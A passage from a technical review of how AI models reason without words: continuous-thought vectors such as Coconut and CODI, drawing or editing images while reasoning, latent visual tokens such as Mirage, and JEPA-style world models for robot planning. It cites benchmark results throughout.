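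Shen and colleagues tested whether CODI's vectors were just abbreviated text. They converted each vector into the token it most resembled, which was often an intermediate result, and trained GPT-2 to write those results out as its reasoning. The trained model scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the operators included, well below CODI's 43.7%. Either the vectors contain useful information that the nearest tokens don't, or the teacher's guidance helps the model in a way that training on those tokens can't.

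Problems with many candidates provide stronger evidence. In one of Suleymanzade and colleagues' tests, the model has to put a plus or minus in front of each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 3, 5 and 7, the answer is 1, from 3 + 5 − 7. They allowed only as many vectors as there were steps, so a model that followed one combination at a time would run out. MUX scored 99.6%, Coconut 92.8% and written reasoning 84.6%. In a second test, which asks whether five cards can make 24, MUX had a smaller lead over written reasoning, 88.7% to 84.3%, and Coconut scored 78.6%.

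So the extra information does help in some cases, mainly when a model has to track several possibilities at once. For ordinary arithmetic, the most successful methods train each vector to represent the tokens of one written equation. The benefit there seems to come largely from packing several words into one step, rather than from expressing something that words cannot.

### What the training costs

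Each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so training Coconut on an example with n thoughts takes n + 1 passes, run one after another. The model can store and reuse earlier results, so n + 1 passes take less than n + 1 times the computation of one, but running them in sequence leaves hardware built for parallel work idle. Training would take far longer with the thousands of steps that current reasoning models write.

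Long chains also make it harder to correct mistakes. In CODI, the first of the six vectors gets its feedback from the answer, at least six steps away, and Shen and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as chains grow. CODI's accuracy peaked at six vectors. Coconut's training became unstable when Hao and colleagues used three vectors per equation instead of two. Published scores for Coconut also differ widely. On Llama 3.2 1B, Suleymanzade and colleagues list 45.3%, while Wei and colleagues got 33.2%.

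For small models, faster answers soon make up for the time spent on training. Shen and colleagues trained CODI on Llama 3.2 1B in about 48 hours on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. On the same type of chip, the finished model answered a question in 0.27 seconds, compared with 0.73 for written reasoning. Saving 0.46 seconds per question makes up for the training time after about 376,000 questions, or fewer if one subtracts the time needed to train a model on written reasoning. A popular chatbot could answer that many in a day. The permanent loss of six points of accuracy is a more serious drawback.

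No one knows whether the saving would hold in a large model. The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the problems are mostly school arithmetic that takes a few steps. Suleymanzade and colleagues did not have the resources to train their 3- and 8-billion-parameter models on the wordier solutions. They also left out two tests of general knowledge and common sense, because earlier work had found that the results of vector methods on these tests varied too much to be reliable.

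Computing the vectors in parallel can reduce the waiting. In a second version of MUX, the model estimates 24 vectors at once, then revises them together in three rounds. On Llama 3.2 1B, this scored 58.0% after training on equations and 57.2% after training on ordinary sentences, where written reasoning scored 53.2%. But with only three rounds, far fewer steps can build on earlier results than when 24 vectors are computed in sequence, so this version loses some of the depth that made continuous thoughts attractive for harder problems.

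Another drawback is that these methods still need written solutions for training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained Coconut on questions and answers alone, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below a model with no reasoning steps. GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote the roughly 385,000 solutions they otherwise used.

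## Reasoning by drawing pictures

Continuous thoughts beat written reasoning mainly on problems with several possibilities to track. The case for pictures is instead that shapes and positions can take many words to describe. Psychologists were arguing about it decades before any computer program could draw pictures to help itself reason.

### Why a diagram can be easier to use than a text

In *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon (1987) called a text and a diagram informationally equivalent if a reader can infer the same facts from both. The two are computationally equivalent only if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

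One of their examples, slightly adapted, is a system of pulleys. A rope runs over pulley A, with a 1 kg weight on its left end and a heavier weight on its right end. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B on the ceiling, down under pulley C and back up to the ceiling. The heavier weight also hangs from pulley C. How heavy is it if nothing moves? The first rope carries 1 kg on each side of pulley A, so pulley A pulls on the second rope with 2 kg. The second rope pulls up with 2 kg on each side of pulley C, or 4 kg in all. The first rope holds up another 1 kg, so the heavier weight is 5 kg.

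The arithmetic is easy, but most readers will have had to look back to check what hangs from what. In a diagram, the next fact they need is usually beside the last one, because the rope leads from one part to the next. Larkin and Simon explained that a diagram groups facts by location, while a reader has to search a text for the next sentence that mentions "pulley A". They added that a diagram helps only people who know how to read it.

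A machine might gain less from this than a person does. A transformer can go straight to the sentence about pulley A without working down a list. It also takes in a picture as a sequence of vectors, and may not benefit from a layout that guides the human eye.

### The argument over mental images

People often feel that they solve such problems by looking at a picture in their heads. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are picture-like, in that distances within the image correspond to distances in the scene. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, argued that mental images are descriptions in a language-like code, and that the feeling of seeing a picture is not evidence of how the brain stores the information.

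Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) had people memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. The participants then closed their eyes, focused on one landmark and imagined a black speck flying to another. The further apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer people took to report that the speck had arrived, as we would expect if they were scanning something with a spatial layout.

Pylyshyn (1981), in *The Imagery Debate*, replied that the participants were drawing on tacit knowledge. People know that a speck takes longer to travel farther, so anyone trying to imagine its flight realistically will wait longer, whatever format the memory has. He reported that the effect disappeared when people used the same kind of mental map to judge the compass direction from one landmark to another without being asked to imagine movement.

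Kosslyn later pointed to brain scans showing that imagining an object activates areas laid out like a map of the visual field. Pylyshyn objected that activity in those areas doesn't show that the brain processes the activity as a picture. The psychologist John Anderson had already argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not show whether mental images are pictures or descriptions, because a theory of descriptions can predict the same response times as a theory of pictures, given suitable assumptions about how people process the descriptions.

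Researchers who work with machines have an advantage because they can delete a model's picture, replace it with a wrong one or supply a perfect one, and see whether the answer changes.

### Marking a picture and drawing a new one

The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) divides "thinking with images" into exploring an image, adding something to it, such as an auxiliary line, and generating a picture of a possible future. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026) divides the field in much the same way. If the delivery robot has a photograph of the yard, it could crop it to check whether the dog's chain is fastened, or draw the yard with the chain at full stretch to see whether the dog can reach the side door. The drawing may be wrong because it depends on what the model knows about dogs and chains, while the crop contains only what was already in the photograph.

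In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested marking and cropping images on 1,200 problems, from geometry to everyday scenes. They left out problems that a model could usually solve from a written caption. In the full procedure, the model names an edit, such as circling an object or drawing a line between two points, and a separate program makes the edit and returns the image. They compared this with ordinary written reasoning, with planning edits that the program never makes, and with receiving images that contain plausible but wrong edits.

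| Model | Written reasoning | Edits planned only | Edits made | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Marking the image gave no general benefit. On geometry, it lowered GPT-5.5's score from 81% to 46%. Planning the edits without making them lowered it to 60%, so the pictures caused only part of the drop. On intuitive physics, o3's score rose from 63% to 75%, though with only 100 problems of each type, small differences could be due to chance.

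The wrong edits show that the models did use the pictures. On problems about several objects in a three-dimensional scene, o3 scored 59% with correct feedback and 35% with corrupted feedback. A model can therefore depend on a picture without benefiting from it. Yan and colleagues found that models usually chose a sensible edit but were weakest at carrying it out accurately.

### Models that draw every step

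Drawing a new picture requires a model that can produce images as well as text. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early method, Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought. The model receives a picture of a small grid and a list of moves, and must predict the outcome. After each move it writes a short sentence, draws the grid as it now looks, and uses both to work out the next step.

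They started from Anole, a model with 7 billion parameters that builds images out of tokens from a fixed codebook, and trained it on between 5,000 and 7,000 worked examples per task. Normal training treats every wrong token as equally wrong, which suits words better than images, since a slightly different shade of ice matters less than a hole where there should be ice. They therefore added a second loss:

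L<sub>D</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(k) × d(k, k<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub>(k) is the probability the model gives to codebook entry k at position i, k<sub>i</sub> is the correct entry, and d is the mean squared difference between the two entries' vectors. For example, with invented distances, putting 10% probability on the wrong shade of ice (distance 0.1) adds 0.01 to the loss, while putting 10% on a hole (distance 3) adds 0.3. Without this loss, accuracy on mazes fell from 93.0% to 74.7%.

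The table compares versions of the same model. In Maze, the model follows directions to one of four labelled places. In MiniBehavior, an agent carries a printer to a table. In FrozenLake, a character crosses ice with holes in it.

| Reasoning | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Text, with a written description of the layout | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
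| Text, without the description | 70.2% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Text and pictures | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Text did better than pictures on two of the three tasks, as long as it included an accurate description of the grid. On FrozenLake, 91% of the errors in written reasoning came from putting holes in the wrong place, so it failed mainly when the model translated the picture into coordinates. The accuracy of written reasoning fell from 94% on the smallest grids to 39% on the largest, while accuracy with pictures stayed above 83%. When Li and colleagues gave the drawings to another model, GPT-4o, its score on FrozenLake rose from 46.6% with written reasoning to 80.2%.

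Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the words altogether in *Visual Planning*. Their model was trained only on images and video, so it had learned no language. It receives a picture of the starting position and draws the position after each move until it reaches the goal. The tasks have the same names as before but are harder, because the model has to find the shortest route itself.

The model first learned from random walks, which taught it to draw legal moves without favouring any of them. It was then trained with reinforcement learning. It drew several candidates for the next picture, and a program compared each with the current picture to identify the move. A move towards the goal earned 1 point, any other legal move earned 0, and an illegal move, such as walking through a wall, earned −5. The table gives the share of problems for which the entire route was correct.

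| Model | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning in text | 72.0% | 21.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on written routes | 68.6% | 60.9% | 31.3% |
| Image-only model, trained on drawn routes | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| Image-only model, with reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% |

When both models learned only from correct routes, the picture model barely outperformed the text model, averaging 56.1% compared with 53.6%. Nearly all of the picture model's lead came from reinforcement learning, which didn't help the text model. On FrozenLake, the text model scored at most 60.1% after reinforcement learning, lower than after training on correct routes. Xu and colleagues blame faulty descriptions, since about a quarter of the layouts that the text model wrote out as coordinates were wrong.

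That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their design and earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the medium. The method also needs a program that can tell from two pictures which move was made and whether it was legal. Such a program is easy to write for a grid but very hard to write for a real scene such as a kitchen.

### Where pictures help and where they don't

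In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison. They trained one model, BAGEL, to solve seven kinds of problem in up to three ways. It drew the state of the scene as it reasoned, wrote the state down (for example, as a table of symbols), or reasoned in words without recording the state. They trained it with next-token prediction for the words and a close relative of diffusion for the pictures.

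Drawing clearly helped on five of the seven:

- working out where the holes are when a folded, punched sheet of paper is opened
- following instructions to add, remove or recolour objects in a scene
- predicting which hole a bouncing ball will enter
- counting the coloured cubes visible from an unseen side of a stack
- judging where things are in a room from several photographs, for some types of question

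In paper folding, the version that drew needed less than a quarter of the training examples to match the version that wrote tables. In the cube task, the written views of the unseen side were almost never right, even when Wu and colleagues checked only the shape, while more than half of the drawn views were right. Reinforcement learning improved every version but didn't close the gap. When both reasoned in words, BAGEL did about as well as a similar model that couldn't draw, so being able to draw hadn't made BAGEL worse at verbal reasoning.

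Drawing brought no clear gain on mazes or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. On mazes, the version that recorded nothing did slightly better than the others. To find out why, the researchers hid every coordinate in the written reasoning and trained small networks to recover the missing positions from the model's internal vectors. Once the model had been trained on mazes, these networks recovered the positions almost perfectly. The model was already tracking its position internally, so a drawing added no new information.

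A mathematical argument in the paper makes the same point. Let O be the pictures or descriptions the model has produced so far, S the true states of the scene, r the next reasoning step, and "past" the original image together with the earlier reasoning. Under certain assumptions,

I(O; r | past) ≤ min( I(O; S), I(r; S, past) )

where I is mutual information, as before. The left side is how much the pictures reduce uncertainty about the next step. It can't exceed what the pictures reveal about the scene, and it can't exceed what the next step depends on. Naming one square of a 5-by-5 maze takes less than five bits, so a detailed drawing is mostly wasted. A half-unfolded sheet of paper with several kinds of hole requires far more.

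Drawing can also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues prove that the error in the final answer is at most the sum of the errors in the reasoning steps and the errors in the pictures. A model that doesn't draw avoids errors in pictures but may make more in its reasoning. The sum is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show which kind of error will be larger in practice.

The evidence is weaker for two of the five successes, the bouncing ball and the rearranged objects. On these tasks, Wu and colleagues did not test a version that wrote down the state, because they thought the model could not handle the coordinates reliably. So the results show that drawing pictures beat keeping no record, but not whether it would beat keeping a good written one.

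### MentisOculi

All of these models were trained on thousands of examples of the task. In *MENTISOCULI* (Latin for "the mind's eye"), Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures help leading models without such training, on problems chosen to favour pictures. They used irregular shapes and positions rather than grid puzzles, because a model can easily describe a grid in short sentences. Each problem takes several steps, and each step depends on the one before.

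| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Form Board | Choose the pieces that exactly fill an outline |
| Hinge Folding | Turn the hinges in a chain of shapes to match an outline |
| Paper Fold | Pick the hole pattern that appears when punched paper is unfolded |
| Rush Hour | Move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park |
| Sliding Puzzle | Restore a scrambled photograph by sliding its tiles |

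A program generates the problems, along with a correct picture of every intermediate step. The problems span five levels of difficulty, requiring one to five steps, with 30 problems at each level and 750 in all.

The models ranged from those that reasoned only in text to those that reasoned only in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL looked at the problem and reasoned in text. Image-generating versions of the two Gemini models, and Emu 3.5, drew pictures between their sentences. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced a video of the solution, and another program extracted the moves from it. The researchers also trained two models to reason with image-like vectors that are never turned into pictures. These did no better overall than the same models trained to answer in text.

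Gemini 3 Pro, which reasoned in text, was the best of the untrained models. No other model reliably beat chance on any task except Form Board, even at the easiest level. At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance, often because it stopped after too few moves. No form of visual reasoning reliably beat text, and the versions that drew pictures often did worse than their text-only counterparts. Zeller and colleagues compared all the types of model on Rush Hour, where the video models never beat chance, even though the scoring overlooked small visual glitches.

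Five doctoral students, including two of the paper's authors, still solved more than 60% of the hardest Rush Hour problems with 30 seconds per problem. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as these people would have with a limit of five to ten seconds. GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on its high reasoning setting as on its low one, but its accuracy barely changed. Worked examples, better prompts and cropping tools didn't consistently help the models either.

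In one of the most informative experiments, the researchers replaced the picture of the car park with a complete list of coordinates, sizes and directions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well with the list as people did with the picture, though people would find the list very hard to use. So the models could plan the moves, but they had trouble getting the layout from the image and keeping track of it.

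The researchers also gave the drawing models correct pictures of every step in place of their own, and the results show that bad drawing wasn't the only problem. On Form Board, accuracy rose well above that of the text-only versions. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, it rose only to about their level, and on the other tasks the models still didn't reliably beat chance. This fits Larkin and Simon's warning that a diagram is no use to someone who can't read it. But GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which produce only text, gained considerably more from the correct pictures, so some models can evidently use them.

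A model's drawings also didn't always match its words. In Rush Hour, the researchers compared the moves in the pictures with the moves in the written answer. Even at the easiest level, about half of the puzzles that a model solved in either form were solved in only one. If the model had been taking its answer from its pictures, the moves would have matched.

A video from Veo 3.1 cost $3.20 per problem, more than 21 times as much as an answer with pictures from Gemini 2.5 and more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer, for roughly the same accuracy.

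### Why the results differ

Training probably explains much of the difference. Both 2026 studies included paper folding. Drawing helped BAGEL after it was trained on 2,357 worked examples with correct pictures, but it didn't help the Gemini models, which had no such training. The models differ and the two versions of the task aren't identical, but the contrast suggests that general training doesn't yet teach models to draw a useful picture and then rely on it. Zeller and colleagues expect that models will need training data made for this purpose.

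Training can't be the whole explanation, because one method works without it. *Reversing the Flow* (Tong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has BAGEL produce an altered version of the image in a question, such as a sharper one or one that extends beyond the frame, and then answer with both images in view. The paper reports consistent improvements across twelve benchmarks.

Tong and colleagues' method differs from MentisOculi in two ways that would make success easier. First, the model draws one picture instead of a chain of them, so errors can't accumulate. If each picture in a chain has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a chain of five has only a 59% chance of being entirely right. Second, on their own benchmark, they chose by hand which alteration suited each type of question. When they left the choice to the model, it produced plausible pictures that often didn't show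 what the question needed. They conclude that models can imagine pictures but can't yet work out which ones are worth imagining.

How much pictures help also depends on how good the written alternative is. They seem to help most when the text version describes the scene badly, as in FrozenLake and the cube task, and least when a short, accurate description is available, as in the mazes. In MentisOculi, a description was possible but long, and the models were bad at both drawing and describing.

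Better image generators might change the outcome, and the models MentisOculi tested already have successors. In later tests of marking and cropping, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Yan and colleagues still found no general benefit, but those models were not drawing new scenes. Another later study, *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether image generators can draw the correct answer to a visual puzzle, such as the missing cell of a pattern. Gemini 3 Pro's image model scored highest with 59.7 points, ahead of GPT Image 1 with 37.6 and two video models with about 21. The Gemini model's scores ranged from 34 for predicting how a scene continues to 92 for drawing a new example of an interaction shown in several pictures.

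So the best drawings are improving unevenly, and the top model did worst at predicting what happens next, which planning needs most. Liu and colleagues did not compare drawing with written reasoning, and their top model was the one that gained nothing from drawing in MentisOculi. Neither study repeats the comparison between drawing and written reasoning with a newer image model.

### Imagery tasks without images

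In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models a task that psychologists had thought impossible without mental imagery. In a classic example, people are asked to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, put a capital J underneath and say what the result looks like. Most people who picture it see an umbrella. Because the answer isn't in the instructions, psychologists took success as evidence that people inspect a mental image and notice something new in it.

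McCarty and Morales wrote dozens of new items of this kind, so that models couldn't remember the answers, and gave them to language models as text. They also gave the items to 100 people. The best models scored significantly higher than the average person, and models did best when they could write more reasoning before answering.

If a system can solve these problems without forming images, solving them doesn't prove that people form images. That removes one argument for Kosslyn's side, and McCarty and Morales suggest that language-like reasoning may be enough. But the models' success doesn't show that people solve the problems that way, since two systems can reach the same answer in different ways. It also doesn't show that the models have nothing picture-like inside them. The maze experiments found positions in BAGEL's internal vectors that nobody had asked it to record, and a language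 model could similarly hold a rough layout of the D and the J. Researchers could test this by changing the part of the vectors that seems to hold the layout and checking whether the model then names a different object.

The models may also have answered by combining written descriptions of letters, which is easier than working out where each line goes. People have written a great deal about what letters look like, including that a D on its side resembles a dome. The instructions also describe the shapes completely in a few words, which Zeller and colleagues tried to prevent. They cite other work that found such mental pictures in models to be fragile.

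The result fits the Rush Hour experiment, in which the same models that failed with a picture did as well as people once they had the coordinates. Much spatial reasoning seems possible in words if someone supplies a good enough description. But a robot in a yard gets its information from a camera and has to describe or draw the scene itself. If it gets the layout wrong, its reasoning will start from that error in either form, and pictures currently take much more computation to make.

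## Image-like vectors and planning by predicted outcomes

Drawing a full picture makes a model work out details the problem doesn't depend on. A person can see whether two jigsaw pieces fit by comparing their edges, but an image generator also has to choose the colour of every patch of sky. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, add that training one model both to generate images and to reason often makes it reason worse. However, BAGEL showed no such harm in the experiments on drawing.

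Some researchers therefore mix image-like vectors into a language model's written reasoning, to try to keep the picture-like content without drawing an image. The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further and gives language no central role. In his approach, a system uses vectors to predict how a scene will change, and chooses its actions by comparing the predictions with a goal.

### Mirage

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, takes in a picture as a set of vectors, one for each small patch. Mirage, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains such a model to produce similar vectors as steps in its reasoning. As in Coconut, the model feeds a few hidden states, called latent visual tokens, back in as inputs and then returns to writing.

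Unlike Coconut, Mirage starts from "helper images" that show what the vectors should contain. For a maze, the helper image is the map with the correct route marked in red arrows. For a jigsaw, it is a candidate piece placed beside the rest of the picture. A larger model received each question with its answer and helper image, and wrote reasoning that refers to the image partway through.

In the first stage of training, the model encodes the helper image and averages the patch vectors down to four. It then learns to write the reasoning and to produce four hidden states that match those averages:

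L = L<sub>visual</sub> + γL<sub>text</sub>

L<sub>visual</sub> is small when each hidden state points in nearly the same direction as its target, and L<sub>text</sub> measures how well the model predicts the words. The weight γ, usually 0.1, sets the balance between the two. The second stage drops L<sub>visual</sub>, so training scores only the text, and the model produces its own four vectors. Because the later words depend on these vectors, training can still adjust them, but towards helping with the answer rather than matching the helper image.

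The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mazes. The model either predicts where a list of moves leads or plans a route itself.

| Training | Predicting the outcome | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 83% | 72% |
| Answers, with image-like vectors | 86% | 76% |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 47% |
| Written reasoning, with image-like vectors | 87% | 58% |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 85% | 51% |
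| The same, with image-like vectors | 89% | 60% |
| Drawn pictures (Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought) | 61% | 11% |

The vectors improved every version, but the largest gain, 11 points on planning, was over a weak baseline. Learning to reason in writing had lowered the planning score from 72% to 47%, perhaps because the larger model's reasoning contained mistakes, and the vectors recovered less than half of that loss. The gain over training on answers alone was four points on planning and one point on jigsaws. The drawing method was at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples, while its developers had used nearly 7,000.

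Removing the first stage lowered the planning score with written reasoning from 58% to 52%, and removing the second lowered it to 21%. More vectors didn't always help, since accuracy at predicting outcomes dropped from 87% with four to 75% with eight. Yang and colleagues also plotted the vectors and found them close to the vectors of real images and far from those of words. The plot doesn't show whether the model uses the vectors.

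### Replacing the vectors with noise

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by overwriting Mirage's vectors before it answered. The fully trained model normally scored 77.0% on maze problems. It scored 77.2% with the same fixed vector in every position and 76.2% with random noise of the usual size and spread. Only values close to zero hurt performance badly, making the model repeat itself and lowering its score to 35.5%. Apparently, Mirage needs vectors of ordinary size in those positions, but their content hardly matters.

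Later methods have the same weakness. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found that four newer models did about as well with uninformative vectors as with their own. Even the correct vectors, computed from the helper images, brought little benefit. They blame the training data, in which most helper images were crops of the original picture. The vector for a crop is a less detailed version of something the model can already see, so the model gains little by using it.

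To test this explanation, they trained one of the models on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with helper images that showed the rotation. It scored 86% when given the correct vectors and 26% when given noise, compared with 25% for guessing. So a model can learn to depend on such vectors. But with vectors it produced itself, it scored only 33%, about the same as a model trained with blank pause tokens. Its vectors had become almost identical from one puzzle to the next.

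Mirage's helper images were more informative than crops because their arrows showed the route. Its insensitivity to its own vectors is therefore more likely to come from failing to produce good ones, or from averaging a whole map into four vectors, which may blur the arrows too much for them to be useful.

If the vectors' content contributes so little to the answers, something else must explain the gains. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two existing methods with their own, which was designed to give the vectors as much visual content as possible. They picked out questions that a model answered correctly only when it used latent visual tokens, then deleted the vectors and kept just the markers that open and close the sequence. In most versions of two of the three methods, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. The markers seem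 to switch the model into a way of answering that it learned in training. Extra computation explained the benefit of replacing words with dots, but it can't be the main cause here, because deleting the vectors also deletes the positions where the model would have done that computation.

Guo and colleagues also moved vectors from one question to another about the same image. If the vectors stored what the model had seen, the second answer should have shifted towards the first. Across all such tests, the model gave the first question's answer 5% to 13% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

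Words did better in a similar role. Li and colleagues turned the helper images used to train Monet, one of the newer models, into captions, and taught the same base model to write such captions as it reasoned. The resulting model scored 85.9% on V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, compared with Monet's 83.3%. Cleaner training data doesn't explain the difference. A version trained on the same cleaned data, but with a single placeholder instead of each caption, scored 82.7%, and Monet retrained on that data scored 79.6%. The captions also affected the model's answers, since accuracy fell to 22.5% when the researchers rewrote them to suggest a wrong answer. This is a harsher test than adding noise, which only removes information.

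### Predicting the encoding of what comes next

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. ("Embedding" is another word for the vector that an encoder produces.) He wanted machines to learn about the world mainly by watching it. A program that learns by predicting every pixel of a video has to guess unpredictable details, such as where each leaf on a tree will be. A JEPA encodes the scene and predicts only the encoding of what is missing or comes next. The encoder learns along with the predictor, so it can leave out details that can't be predicted. For the delivery robot, the encoding could include the length of the dog's chain, which helps predict whether the dog can reach the side door, and leave out how the dog's fur will lie.

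The largest published test of the idea is a system from Meta that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun is one of its developers. They hid parts of each clip and minimised

‖P<sub>φ</sub>(Δ<sub>y</sub>, E<sub>θ</sub>(x)) − sg(E<sub>θ̄</sub>(y))‖<sub>1</sub>

Here y is the full clip, x is the clip with parts missing, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ<sub>y</sub> marks which parts are missing. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two encodings, over only the missing parts.

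The system could reduce this loss to zero without learning anything. If the encoder gave every clip the same vector, the predictor would always be right. Researchers call this collapse. Meta's Large Concept Model avoided it by keeping its sentence encoder fixed, but that isn't possible when the encoder itself is being trained.

V-JEPA 2 uses a second encoder, E<sub>θ̄</sub>, to produce the targets. Its settings θ̄ are a running average of the main encoder's settings θ:

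θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

If m were 0.999, the second encoder would move a thousandth of the way towards the first at each step. The "sg", for stop-gradient, means training treats the target as fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by improving the prediction, not by making the target easier to predict. A constant encoding would still have zero loss, and these measures make training unlikely to produce one but don't rule it out.

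LeWorldModel, or LeWM, a smaller design from 2026, does without the second encoder and penalises collapse directly. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives its loss as

E‖P(E(o<sub>k</sub>), g(a<sub>k</sub>)) − E(o<sub>k+1</sub>)‖² + λR(E)

where the first E is an average over the training data, o<sub>k</sub> is what the robot observes at step k, g(a<sub>k</sub>) is an encoding of its action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty R. The penalty is large when the encodings don't spread out, so a constant is no longer a free solution.

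Some evidence suggests that this kind of training captures how events unfold. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2 kitchen videos that stopped one second before a new action and trained a small added network to predict that action. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used an 8-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

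However, unpredictable details can still be important. Whether the dog will suddenly bolt may be impossible to predict and still matter more to the robot than anything else in the yard. The loss rewards an encoder for keeping what it can predict, regardless of what a later task will need.

### Moving a cup with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 learned from videos that don't record anyone's commands, so it couldn't predict the effect of a robot's own movements. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm together with the arm's recorded movements. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. It plans as follows:

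1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into vectors.
2. The planner draws 800 possible actions at random.
3. The predictor works out the encoding of the scene after each action.
4. The planner measures how far each predicted encoding is from the goal's.
5. It draws 800 new actions close to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds in all.
6. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

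The distance in step 4 is

‖P(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>; s, z) − z<sub>g</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>

where a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>T</sub> are the actions, s is the arm's position, z is the encoding of the current scene and z<sub>g</sub> is that of the goal. Suppose each encoding had only two numbers and the goal were (4, 1). If moving left led to (3, 1), moving right to (1, 2) and moving up to (4, 3), the distances would be 1, 4 and 2, and the arm would move left.

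The real encodings are much longer. Each image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers in all. The image itself has only 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels in three colours), so the method's advantage is that its encodings are easier to predict and compare, rather than shorter.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded movements, and with Cosmos, a video generator they adapted for planning. They tested Cosmos only in the second lab.

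| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

Each figure for a single lab comes from ten trials, so a ten-point gap reflects one trial. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took 4 minutes, although Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. At Cosmos's speed, picking up and placing one object would take more than an hour. But Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, 23 times as many as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, and it also works with compressed vectors before producing a video. So the results favour this small predictor over that large generator, but they don't show how much of the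 advantage comes from ignoring detail.

The system failed most often at grasping the box, which required opening the gripper to the right width. It was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. More importantly, it needed people's help to plan the pick-and-place tasks. They gave it three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and fixed how many steps it should spend on each.

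### Why nearer is not always closer

Assran and colleagues attributed the trouble with long tasks to accumulating prediction errors and to the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with plan length. Work on the 2026 successors suggests that the distance measure is also at fault. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) trained predictors on five encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and the newer V-JEPA 2.1, for simulated tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. When predicting five steps ahead, the predictors reliably distinguished an expert's actions from random ones only if the target was five to ten steps away. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most consistent encoder, but a predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range.

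The researchers then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. Success still fell from 92% with targets five steps away to 41% with targets twenty steps away. Success with the learned model was 40% at that distance, so better predictions would hardly have helped. The planner fails because reaching a goal sometimes requires moving away from it first. If a fence stands between the delivery robot and the side door, the robot has to walk away from the door to reach the gate, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead will reject every action that takes it farther from the door.

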